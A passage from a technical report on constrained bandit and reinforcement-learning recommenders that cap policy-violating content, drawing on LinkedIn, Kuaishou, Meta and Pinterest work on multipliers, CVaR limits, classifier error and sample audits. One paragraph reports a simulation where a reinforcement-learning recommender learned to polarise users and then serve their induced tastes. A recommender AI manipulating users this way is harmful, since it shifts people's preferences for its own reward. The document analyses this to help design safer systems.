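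The constant weight's result in the last column may be the most useful one for content policy. The constant weight removed 65% of violations counted by request but only 28% counted by domain, so large domains improved and many small ones hardly did. A single penalty for a whole platform could likewise lower the overall violation rate while barely changing the rate in a language with few users.

### Which of LinkedIn's limits hold

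The email system that Nguyen and colleagues built for LinkedIn has limits at three levels. Every week it chooses the probability x of sending each campaign to each member so as to

maximise the sum of x × (chance of a purchase) × (its long-term value),

subject to a ceiling on total unsubscribes, minimum numbers of emails for business and consumer products, and a maximum number of emails per member. It draws the chances of a purchase and of an unsubscribe by Thompson sampling and hands them to a linear program with up to tens of billions of variables. The solver works with multipliers, like the methods described earlier, but finds their values before any email goes out, so it needs no period of excess to build them up.

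The limits are constraints in the optimization program, so a plan cannot violate them to earn more revenue. Because the system knows how many emails it plans to send, it can enforce the caps and minimums on emails directly, apart from small errors from the solver and from converting probabilities into sends. Unsubscribes happen later, so the program can limit only their predicted number, and the actual number may exceed the limit.

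The gap can be large because an optimiser tends to select options whose risk the model has underestimated. Suppose every email has a 0.1% chance of causing an unsubscribe, but the model predicts 0.05% for half of them and 0.15% for the rest. If all emails are equally valuable, an optimiser limited to 100 predicted unsubscribes will send 200,000 emails from the half with the lower prediction, and the true expected number of unsubscribes will be 200. A limit on policy violations has the same weakness if it relies on classifier scores.

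Because unsubscribes are very rare, Nguyen and colleagues correct the predicted probabilities against observed frequencies before the program uses them. In their tests on synthetic data, the program broke the overall limit when it relied on a linear model of non-linear costs, even though the predicted costs satisfied the limit. With neural networks, violations stayed near or below zero. A learner without the program earned the most but consistently broke the limits.

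In another simulation, exploration changed unsubscribes by at most 2%, regardless of model quality. But the simulation compared each model with the same model without exploration, so it does not show whether a poor model exceeded the ceiling even without exploration.

The live test ran for seven weeks. Both groups had the same limits, but only one group's system explored. That group's revenue was 3.08% higher (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 5.99%) and its unsubscribe rate was 1.51% lower (0.72% to 2.25%), while its purchase rate hardly changed. Exploration improved both the reward and the constrained metric, probably because it gave the models better data. The test does not measure how much revenue the limits cost, and the results do not show how close unsubscribes came to the ceiling. Unsubscribing, like tapping "not interested" on X, is also a sign of annoyance rather than evidence that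 content broke a rule.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a field experiment on a short-video platform in which the recommender was retrained on data from a content campaign. It then reinforced the engagement loops that the campaign was supposed to weaken. A test that stops before the learner has retrained on the new data would miss such an effect. Each system in the experiment learned only from its own group of users, and any test of a violation limit should copy this design.

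### No live test of a violation limit

As of October 2026, no company appears to have published a live test in which a constrained bandit kept the rate of policy violations under a limit. Alibaba's test comes closest because it involved fake orders, which break a marketplace's rules, but the limit was on lost sales. Daulton and colleagues constrained the reliability of uploads at Facebook. Meta uses a bandit that learns from violations, but it is used to prioritize posts for human review, not to select which posts users see.

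Kalra (2024) measured exposure to hateful posts in an experiment with 5 million users of an Indian video platform. The experiment set no limit on this exposure but replaced the platform's ranking with random delivery, which reduced exposure by 27% and use of the platform by 35%.

YouTube has enforced a hard limit on individual recommendations in live traffic, though the limit was on the age of videos, not on their content. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a system in which a language model generates the identifiers of videos to recommend, and a filter blocks any identifier not on a permitted list. On a feed of short videos, the list contained only uploads from the last seven days. All of the system's suggestions complied, and when YouTube added them to the feed's other candidates, the click-through rate rose by 0.15% (0.01% to 0.29%). The same filter could enforce a list of approved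 videos, but the accuracy of that list would depend on the classifier or reviewers that judged the videos, whereas upload dates are already recorded.

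## Constrained reinforcement learning over whole sessions

A bandit learner penalizes each item only for its own chance of breaking the rules. This works if watching an item doesn't change what the user wants next. If it does, a series of individually acceptable items can lead to violations that none of their scores predict.

To see how large the effect could be in the invented example, suppose every edgy item has a 10% chance of making the user search for stronger material, and that such a user opens five items of the violating type before moving on. Half of these break the rules, so each search leads to 2.5 violations on average. The full expected cost of an edgy item is

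0.05 + 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.30,

six times the classifier's estimate. The even mix of plain and edgy items still has a measured rate of 3%, but it now leads to about 0.155 violations per showing. To hold that figure at 0.03, the operator would have to cut edgy items from half of the slots to about 7%.

A learner that plans ahead can account for such effects, but it can also exploit them. In the simulation of *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a reinforcement learner first identified the user's type, then polarised the user, and finally served content that matched the tastes it had produced. A crude policy that did not do this earned a similar reward, but retraining repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy, which also worked on simulated users not seen in training. A bandit gains nothing from changing a user's tastes because it ignores later rewards. Planning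 over sessions may therefore make drift worse if the reward covers the long term but the constraint does not.

The safeguards of conservative bandits are also weaker when actions affect later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to states in which the learner cannot meet its condition. Returning to the baseline may not help at once, because the baseline now starts from a worse state than it would have reached alone. The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, therefore applies the budget check of conservative bandits to whole policies instead of single actions. The condition concerns reward, and the analysis assumes finitely many states, with every state reachable from every other under any policy. A user who has left for good, or whose tastes have changed permanently,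 violates this reachability assumption.

### Separate value functions for reward and cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary one. For a policy π, two value functions give the expected totals from state s onward:

V_r(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s,
V_c(s) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

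The problem is to

maximise E[V_r(s₀)] subject to E[V_c(s₀)] ≤ d,

where d limits the session's total cost. With γ = 0.95, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 20, so a limit of 3% per showing corresponds to d = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

The cost of a single choice now has two parts:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V_c(next state)].

An integrity classifier estimates the first part. The second includes the user's later searches, if the platform records them as costs. With a multiplier λ, the learner favours actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r is the corresponding total for reward. This is the penalised ranking score with long-run totals in place of immediate values.

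In practice, one neural network, the actor, chooses the items, and other networks, the critics, estimate the value functions. A critic learns from the difference between its estimate for one state and the sum of the reward or cost that follows and its estimate for the next state. It can learn before the session ends, but it needs enough examples of the signal it predicts. Violations are rare, so a critic that predicts cost has few examples to learn from.

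### Kuaishou's two-stage method

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the Chinese company Kuaishou that is in full use on a short-video platform. A session lasts from when the user opens the app until they leave it. The state includes the user's history and features of the candidate videos. The learner maximises total watch time subject to minimum totals for other responses, such as likes, shares and comments. None of the constraints cover content policy violations.

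These other responses are rare. In KuaiRand, a public dataset with 68 million records of users and videos, 1.61% of records include a like, 0.24% a comment and 0.048% a negative reaction labelled "hate". A single critic trained on a weighted sum of all responses learns mostly about watch time, which every view produces. Kuaishou's system therefore trains a separate critic for each response, which also lets each response have its own discount factor. In a test on one day of data, separate critics improved the correlation with actual session totals by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. Cai and colleagues consider an improvement of 0.1% significant.

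Training then has two stages:

1. For each auxiliary response, train a policy that maximises only that response.
2. Train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage.

The second stage measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the items that the main policy shows. With one auxiliary policy π₂, the best main policy satisfies

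π(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/λ),

where the advantage A is the extra watch time, over the rest of the session, that item a brings compared with the main policy's usual choice. Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ shows that the main policy favours items with a high A + λ log π₂. An item thus pays a penalty for being unpopular with the auxiliary policy, and λ is once more a fixed price.

Cai and colleagues use the same λ for every auxiliary response and do not adjust it to meet a limit, so the minimum totals appear in the problem statement but not in the update that trains the policy. They share one value because each set of multipliers requires a long training run, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. They call a shared value "more practical for the production system" but say that separate values would probably perform better.

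*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains why soft constraints were acceptable. Platforms compete for a user's limited time, but a user can share videos on several platforms, so Kuaishou could tolerate losing a few shares. An operator would rarely reason this way about policy violations.

To apply the method to a content policy, the operator could train π₂ to avoid violations. In the invented example, suppose this cautious policy shows 98% plain, 1.5% edgy and 0.5% violating items. Using the expected rewards as advantages, the main policy becomes:

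| λ | Plain | Edgy | Violating | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.4% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 87.4% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 64.9% | 33% |

Staying close to a cautious policy does not by itself keep the feed within the 3% limit. If π₂ gave violating items zero probability, the main policy would never show them at any λ, but a neural network's usual output layer gives every item at least a small probability.

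### Offline and live results at Kuaishou

For the offline test, Cai and colleagues used the 150 most-viewed videos in KuaiRand. The table shows changes relative to a policy that imitates the logged recommendations. RCPO is an older constrained method that in this test trains on a weighted sum of the responses. The Pareto method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on every response at once.

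| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, one critic | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| RCPO, separate critics | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Pareto method | −7.4% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The last column matters most for a content policy because hate is the rarest response here and the only one that should stay low. With one critic, it rose by 28% even though it was part of the training signal. With separate critics, it fell. A violation cost that occurs in a few showings out of 10,000 could likewise have little effect if the operator simply subtracts it from a dense reward before training the critic. The two-stage method did better still, but its estimated hate rate fell only from about 2.3 to 1.9 per 10,000 showings, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

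The offline test also leaves out much of what distinguishes sessions from single recommendations. Like the Safe Exploration Algorithm, it weights each logged response by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, but it caps the weight. A full correction would multiply these ratios over the whole session. If the new policy were 1.5 times as likely to make each of 20 logged choices, that session would get a weight of about 3,300, making the estimate extremely noisy. The test avoids this by using only the current choice's ratio, but it then takes the user's situation as given. Its estimates therefore capture little of how the new policy would have changed users' tastes.

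Cai and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and found that raising it did not always protect the auxiliary responses. Watch time fell as λ rose, but interactions peaked at 0.0001. They suggest that overly strong constraints disturb the policy's learning. For a ranker with known scores, a higher penalty can never raise the violation rate, but an operator can't count on that when the policy is still learning.

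In the live test, each method ranked videos for a random group of users. The models trained for a couple of days and then stayed fixed for a one-day comparison with the platform's standard ranker.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

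Staying close to the interaction policy preserved about two thirds of its gain in shares while adding watch time. Comments still fell under every method. The drop of 0.619% is smaller than the 1% change in interactions that Cai and colleagues regard as significant, but a strict floor at the old level would have rejected this policy. The one-day test could not detect slow changes in taste, and the training objective excludes anything that happens after the user closes the app. If a session leaves someone wanting more extreme videos the next day, that session's cost does not include that effect.

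### A recommender with a learned violation detector

*Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to limiting violations, but of a customer's wishes rather than a content policy. The system recommends shoes, and the customer replies with comments, such as a request for a different heel. A recommendation violates the constraint if it contradicts something the customer said earlier in the session, so a shoe that was acceptable in the first round can be a violation in the third.

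A neural network, the discriminator, learns to recognise contradictions by comparing pictures of shoes with the comments. Its output C is the cost. The recommender learns from r − λC, where the reward r increases with the recommended shoe's similarity to the desired one. After each session, the discriminator trains on the new data, and λ follows the usual multiplier update with a limit of 0.5. The recommender has the largest learning rate and λ the smallest. The system also rejects some recommendations and picks another shoe when the discriminator's output indicates a likely contradiction.

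Zhang and colleagues trained the system on 100,000 sessions with a simulated customer and tested it on 100 sessions with shoes that were not in the training data. Each contradicted attribute counts as one violation, so a single shoe can produce several.

| Method | Found the shoe within 10 rounds | Average rounds | Violations per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no constraint | 19% | 26.75 | 70.02 |
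| Exact matching against earlier comments | 52% | 12.72 | 16.47 |
| Learned detector | 74% | 10.91 | 11.32 |

Part of the fall in violations comes from shorter sessions. Violations per round fell by 60%, from about 2.6 to 1.0, while total violations per session fell by 84%. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the multiplier from that of outright rejection.

During training, λ rose and then settled at 0.04. Such a small multiplier was probably enough because the customer's comments describe the shoe they want, so following those comments helps the learner earn reward. In a feed, items that violate policy often earn more reward than the alternatives, and when they do, the multiplier has to stay high. In the invented example, it settles at 2.5.

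The same method worked on a text generator trained on restaurant and shop reviews, where the constraint was to write only positive ones. The reward here was based on how real a review looked, not on whether it was positive. The share of negative reviews fell from 40.4% to 10.5%, with a small loss of variety.

### Limits for the worst-off users

The constraint on V_c is an average over all sessions, so a learner can meet it by concentrating the harm. Suppose 4.1% of users see only violating items and everyone else sees only plain ones. The average violation rate is 0.03, exactly at the limit. Among the worst-off 5% of users, 82% see only violating items, and the average rate in this group is

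0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.01 ≈ 0.41.

This group average is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at the 5% level. If Z is a user's violation rate, it equals

CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)]/0.05.

The best ν is a rate that separates the worst-off 5% from everyone else. In this population ν = 0.01, which again gives 0.01 + 0.041 × 0.49/0.05 ≈ 0.41.

A learner can enforce a limit on CVaR by adjusting ν and a multiplier λ along with its policy. The penalty is then zero for users below ν and λ/0.05, or 20λ, for each unit above it. The penalty on the next item therefore depends on what the user has already seen, so the state has to include that history. A constrained decision process allows this.

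With CVaR limited to 0.03, at most about 0.2% of users could see only violating items while the rest saw plain ones. The even mix of plain and edgy items for everyone would still qualify and earn 0.55, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce reward if all users are alike. It reduces reward more if a few users strongly prefer violating items, because an average limit lets the learner earn the most from those users.

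An operator also has to choose whether to limit the violation rate per user or per session. If every session has 20 items and every item has a 3% chance of violating, chance alone gives the worst 5% of sessions about 2.5 violations each, or 12% of their items. This feed would fail a session-level CVaR limit of 3%, even though the risk is the same in every session. When CVaR is computed per user over hundreds of items, chance matters less, and the result mostly reflects real differences in what people see.

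*Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh et al., 2020) applies CVaR to recommendations. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method adjusts the policy's parameters step by step to increase positive feedback while limiting users' cumulative exposure to "health risk". This addresses both problems with an average limit on single items, because the measure adds up exposure along the sequence and focuses on the users with the most exposure.

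In a test on personalised advertisements in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), algorithms with a CVaR constraint had a lower expected reward than ordinary ones but did better in their worst cases. The constraint guarded against low rewards, so the worst cases were visits that earned little, whatever the advertisements contained. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* also uses CVaR, but to protect the users whom a recommender serves least well. Its training speed was competitive with that of the fastest standard method, which suggests that the calculation need not be an obstacle.

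### Harm the recommender never shows

A limit on recommended items cannot cover every effect of recommendations. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues at Cornell, Meta and Northeastern, 2024) studies a recommender that never shows a harmful item. Users who reject its suggestions can still choose anything from elsewhere, including harmful items.

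In the model, every item has a score for how much the user likes it. If the recommended items have a total score of S, the user accepts one of them with probability

p_click = S/(S + k),

where k is a constant. A user who declines picks from everything in existence in proportion to the scores. If harmful items make up a share h of the total score, then

p_harm = (1 − p_click) × h.

The operator maximises p_click − λp_harm, which equals

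(1 + λh) × p_click − λh.

If tastes are fixed, h is a constant, and the expression rises with p_click whatever λ is. The most clickable recommendations are therefore best at every λ, so the harm penalty does not change the feed.

In the full model, the user's profile shifts after each choice, partly toward the chosen item and partly back toward the user's original tastes. A permitted film that resembles harmful ones can therefore raise h, which is a reason to recommend an equally popular film that doesn't resemble them. Chee and colleagues look for the policy that performs best once the profile has settled.

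Chee and colleagues prove that an operator can fall short of the best policy by any amount when alternating between finding the best recommendations for current tastes and working out where tastes settle. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so the operator picks the most clickable items and ignores λ. A platform that regularly retrains an engagement ranker on its users' latest behaviour follows much the same procedure, so retraining alone is unlikely to correct the problem. Chee and colleagues' method instead calculates how a small change in the policy would move the settled profile and adjusts the policy accordingly.

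The test used film ratings from MovieLens. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any of five categories, such as violence or nudity. Each genre had 100 films and 100 users, λ was 100, and the recommender suggested one film at a time. The table compares the method with the best policy for fixed tastes, after users' tastes have settled under each.

| Genre | Clicks, tastes assumed fixed | Clicks, changes anticipated | Harm, tastes assumed fixed | Harm, changes anticipated |
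|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 64.5% | 67.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 64.5% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 60.3% | 64.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Sci-fi | 74.9% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Anticipating changes in taste reduced harmful choices by 15% to 31% and also raised clicks. The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% is relative to random recommendations, which no platform would deploy. The paper also claims that the method had more clicks and less harm than all alternatives in every genre, but for fantasy films the alternating procedure matched it on harm and had slightly more clicks, at 66.2%.

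The test uses real ratings but simulated reactions, which assume that people's tastes change as the model predicts. The method's advantage shrank when users returned more strongly to their original tastes, and when harmful items influenced tastes more strongly relative to harmless ones. The main conclusion depends less on these details. No recommended item in this model violates policy, so any limit on recommended violations is satisfied, yet the choice of recommendations still affects how much harmful content people consume.

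### What remains true with neural networks

Theory for constrained decision processes has become much stronger, but mostly for simpler learners. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, prove that over K sessions both regret and positive violation can be of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between sessions and no policy stays below the limit by a margin. The previous best rate for such problems was K^(3/4). For a million sessions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rate reduces the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000.

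Yu and colleagues' proof requires rewards, costs and transition probabilities to be weighted sums of features known in advance. The learner must also see the full reward and cost functions after each session, including for choices it did not make. A deep recommender learns its features during training and has no such formula for how users' tastes change, so their bounds do not cover it. Garcelon and colleagues' guarantee, which is for finitely many states, does not cover it either.

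Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap stays close to zero if the network can approximate any policy closely enough. A nearly correct multiplier therefore exists, but the result doesn't guarantee that training will find a good policy for it.

For any network, however badly the critics predict, the total measured excess is at most the rise in λ divided by η, because this bound follows from the multiplier's update rule alone. An operator can check it while the system runs. With a network, however, λ is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded. The bound on the excess also requires the update rule to run without a ceiling on λ. Zhang and colleagues kept λ at or below 1, and once λ reaches such a ceiling, the excess can accumulate without limit. Kuaishou's fixed λ provides no such bound.

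An operator can also test a finished policy before releasing it. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes a method, Safe OPG, that divides the logged data in half and requires a lower bound on a new policy's reward to exceed 95% of the old policy's average. A similar test could require an upper bound on cost to stay below τ. It would need only the probabilities with which the network chooses items, however it learned them. For whole sessions, though, estimates from logged data involve the multiplying ratios described above. A small live trial avoids these ratios, but it exposes some users to an untested policy and has to last long enough for tastes to change.

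## What happens when the classifier that measures violations is wrong

The methods described so far limit the measured violation rate, which is computed from the operator's cost signal. Their guarantees extend to the true rate, which a correct human review would find, only if that signal is right on average for the items users see. People cannot review every recommendation, so on a large platform the signal usually comes from an integrity classifier.

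Suppose the classifier gives a violating-type item a 0.02 probability of breaking the rules when the true probability is 0.50. At λ = 2.5, the item scores 0.80 − 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.75, compared with 0.475 for plain and edgy items. If there are enough such items, the learner fills the feed with them. The measured violation rate is then 0.02, which meets the limit of 0.03, but the true rate is 0.50.

A multiplier makes this slightly worse, because a measured rate below the limit lowers λ. With η = 1, λ falls by 0.01 per round and reaches zero after 250 rounds. A very high fixed penalty doesn't solve it either. At λ = 25, the weight that kept every winning item's estimated probability within 0.03, the misrated item still scores 0.30, higher than a plain item's 0.25.

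### Why accuracy on random items is misleading

A classifier can be accurate on nearly all items and still fail, because a ranker like LinkedIn's email optimiser tends to select items whose risk the classifier has underestimated.

Suppose each request has 300 candidates, 100 of each type. The classifier gives 1% of violating-type items a low rating of 0.02 and rates everything else correctly. On a random candidate, its estimate is too low by 0.16 percentage points on average. However, 63% of requests include at least one misrated item, and at λ = 2.5 a misrated item takes the top place in those requests. If the system splits the top place evenly between plain and edgy items in the remaining requests, the true violation rate at the top is 33% and the measured rate is 2.4%. The average error there is about 30 percentage points, roughly 190 times the error on random candidates.

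An experiment at Pinterest suggests that real systems have a milder form of this problem. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removed items whose classifier score for a content category was above a threshold. The researchers estimated the category's share of impressions both from the classifier's scores and from a language model's labels on a sample.

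| Category | Drop according to classifier scores | Drop according to language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Second | 36.0% | 23.5% |

Both estimates have sampling error, and Xu and colleagues consider the two methods to agree in sign and magnitude. Still, the improvement was larger by the classifier's measure in both categories, as one would expect if the classifier underrated some of the replacement items. Xu and colleagues do not name the categories or say whether the content in them broke any rules.

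Test results also depend heavily on where the test items come from. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares several language models that can read both text and images, using 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 97% of the violations, and 88% of the posts it flagged were violations. On random posts these figures fell to 67% and 55%. The random sample contained only about 27 violating posts, so the 67% has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is still smaller than the 30-point drop. Bluesky's own system found 12% of the violations in the random sample. Among unmoderated posts that closely resembled moderated ones, about 35% broke the rules. A ranker that promotes whatever the moderation system misses would select from posts like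 these.

### Random noise and systematic error

An error is random if it would differ on another try and averages to zero. It is systematic if the classifier makes the same mistake on every item of a certain kind. Random noise that is independent across measurements mostly cancels out in a long-run total, although it rules out some stricter guarantees, as explained in the section on separate limits. Noise in the scores that the ranker uses does not cancel, because the ranker favors items whose errors make them look better.

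A recommender that picks the items with the lowest predicted violation probabilities tends to pick items whose probabilities the classifier underestimates. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) shows the equivalent effect for predicted click rates on advertisements and calls it maximization bias. Suppose every item has a true violation probability of 5%, and the classifier rates it at 3% or 7% with equal chance. The lower of two such ratings averages 4%, and the lowest of ten is almost always 3%. If the operator's limit is 3%, a feed that always shows the lowest-rated of ten items appears to be at the limit, but its true violation rate is 5%.

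Fan and colleagues correct for this by shrinking all predictions toward their average. They choose the amount by measuring how much the predictions change when they retrain the model, for instance with different random seeds. This leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, but it cannot correct systematic errors, which recur in every retrained model and so don't add to the measured variation.

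Language models used as moderators make many systematic errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo had few false alarms but the most misses. Across 25 combinations of model and test set, the error rates hardly changed between random seeds (standard deviation of at most 0.012), so running the same model again would not reveal its mistakes.

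Some of these errors are concentrated in particular groups or kinds of post. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the moderation model LlamaGuard 3 often flagged slurs even when members of the targeted group had reclaimed them. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), models tested on a set of news comments frequently missed unsafe ones when the judgement depended on the writer's intent. In a feed, such false alarms reduce the reach of posts that use reclaimed slurs, while unsafe posts that the classifier misses receive almost no penalty.

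### Error rates of language models in 2026

Pinterest uses language models to estimate the share of views that go to violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these models with a single review by a trained person who is not a policy expert, treating policy experts' labels as correct. The table gives the differences in percentage points for one policy area.

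| Labeller | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three language-model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 |

The models are roughly comparable to one human reviewer, but they err in different directions. Their labels also depend on how the prompt is worded. In Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, GPT-5 labelled the same posts for adult content using two different prompts. The share it flagged was 6 percentage points below a human reviewer's with one prompt and 15 points above it with the other. An operator who switched prompts would see the measured violation rate jump even if the feed stayed the same.

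False alarms distort the measured rate most when violations are rare. If a labeller finds a share s of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the compliant items, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the true rate is 0.1%, s = 0.9 and f = 0.001, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. Real false-alarm rates can be far higher. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku labelled 1.25 million news comments and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. It caught 65.1% of the comments that the reference labels marked as toxic and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the rest. The formula implies that about 7.6% were toxic, about a third of the measured share.

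False alarms push the measured violation rate above the true rate, while selection by the ranker pushes it below. Which effect is larger depends on how the operator uses the classifier. If the same classifier sets the penalty and measures the result, the ranker demotes falsely flagged items, and the violations the classifier missed stay in the feed.

### Late labels, changing rules and unread languages

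Labels often arrive after a post has already received most of its views. Dobi and colleagues report that human labelling took days to weeks, while labelling by language models took less than a day. The learner can use a late label to judge similar posts, but it cannot undo the violations that have already occurred. If the learner uses a multiplier, the delay also causes the swings described earlier.

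Policies also change, and they are long. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's content policy and 3,000 in Bluesky's. When a rule changes, the true violation rate can change overnight even if the feed stays the same, and a classifier trained on the old rule still measures violations of the old one. Pinterest's experts relabel a fixed set of posts after each change, which shows how many posts switch between violating and compliant. Tian and colleagues then test every human team and language model against the new labels.

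Uneven language coverage can create a part of the feed where the penalty has no effect. Suppose 5% of showings are in a language that the classifier cannot read, and it scores every item in that language 0.01. The penalty is then the same for all of those items, so engagement alone determines their order and violating items outrank compliant ones at any λ. The true violation rate in that language is 50%. If every other language is exactly at 3%, the true rate for the whole platform is about 5.4%, but the measured rate is 2.9%. Meta labels samples in several languages to estimate how often users see violations. It considers the result representative of the world and says its enforcement covers many more languages than the samples do.

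### Creators who adapt

A learner can only promote misrated items that already exist, but creators add more by copying what spreads, even if they know nothing about the classifier. In the example with 300 candidates, if this copying raises the misrated share of violating-type items from 1% to 5%, more than 99% of requests include at least one misrated item. The true violation rate at the top of the feed then rises from 33% to almost 50%, even though the classifier is no worse at rating any particular item.

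*After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) models a related effect on quality. In the model, a platform shows each new video to a small trial audience and passes the successful ones on to larger audiences. When the amount of new content triples, nearly everything that reaches the largest audience is still good. But if the added videos are made to just pass the trial measurements, only about 7% of what reaches that audience is good. All the numbers are illustrative, so the model demonstrates a mechanism but can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be on a real platform.

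Some people also try to get violating posts past the classifiers, so a classifier's accuracy on last year's posts may be a poor guide to its accuracy today.

### Meta's bandit for recalibrating risk models

Meta built a contextual bandit to keep up with such changes. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain that Meta has many risk models, ranging from neural networks to simple rules that match phrases, and that which ones are reliable keeps changing. The bandit's inputs are the scores that these models give to a post. It works as follows:

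1. It multiplies each model's score by a factor learned for that model and that range of scores. An added margin makes the factor larger when there is little data.
2. It takes the highest result as the post's predicted severity.
3. A human reviewer judges the post. The reviewer's verdict, which is zero if the post breaks no rule, updates the factors.

In symbols, with xᵢ as the score from model i, βᵢ as its factor and uᵢ as the margin,

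predicted severity = the largest value of (βᵢ + uᵢ) × xᵢ over all models i.

The factors change every five minutes, and older verdicts count for less. When a new kind of abuse appears, engineers can quickly write a specialised risk model for it, and the bandit learns from the reviewers' verdicts how much weight to give that model. Racist abuse of footballers after the 2021 European Championship final was one such case.

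The bandit orders the review queue, not the feed. Meta's main measure of success is "Integrity Value", which for each post equals

(predicted future views + a constant) × severity.

In a test from 9 to 20 August 2021, reviewers handled about 960,000 posts chosen by the bandit and about 1.2 million chosen by the previous system, which used a single model for all kinds of violation. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit raised Integrity Value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more review hours a year to match it. The test measured the value of the posts sent for review, so it does not show how much the violation rate in the feed fell.

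A ranker could use the same recalibrated estimates for its penalty. The added margin would then demote posts about which the models are uncertain, whereas in the review queue it moves them forward. But if every risk model gives a post a score of zero, the post's predicted severity is zero whatever the factors and margins are, so the bandit never selects it for review. To find violations that all the models miss, an operator has to review posts that none of them flagged.

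### Auditing a random sample of impressions

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of impressions from the feed, chosen without any classifier. An impression is one showing of an item to one user, so items that the ranker promotes enter the sample in proportion to how often users saw them. Meta estimates its published violation rates this way, although for some violation types it samples more heavily where violations are more likely.

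The difficulty is the number of labels. To measure a rate p to within a margin h at 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

labelled impressions. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995/0.0001², or about 192,000. Only about 96 of them would be violations. A separate estimate of the same precision for each of 50 languages would take 9.6 million labels.

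When violations are rarer still, platforms often report only an upper limit. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes a large social network where the rates were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and reviewers found no violations at all on many days. If none of 10,000 random impressions breaks a rule, the simplest 97.5% upper limit is about 0.037%. A true rate of 0.001% would also usually produce a sample with no violations, so the operator cannot tell from a daily audit of this size whether such a rate has doubled.

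Human reviewers also make mistakes. If 0.05% of items violate policy, a reviewer who wrongly flags one compliant item in 2,000 doubles the measured violation rate. Meta may therefore have two people label the same sample and a third settle disagreements.

A cheaper labeller with known error rates might seem to avoid these costs. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction, which solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

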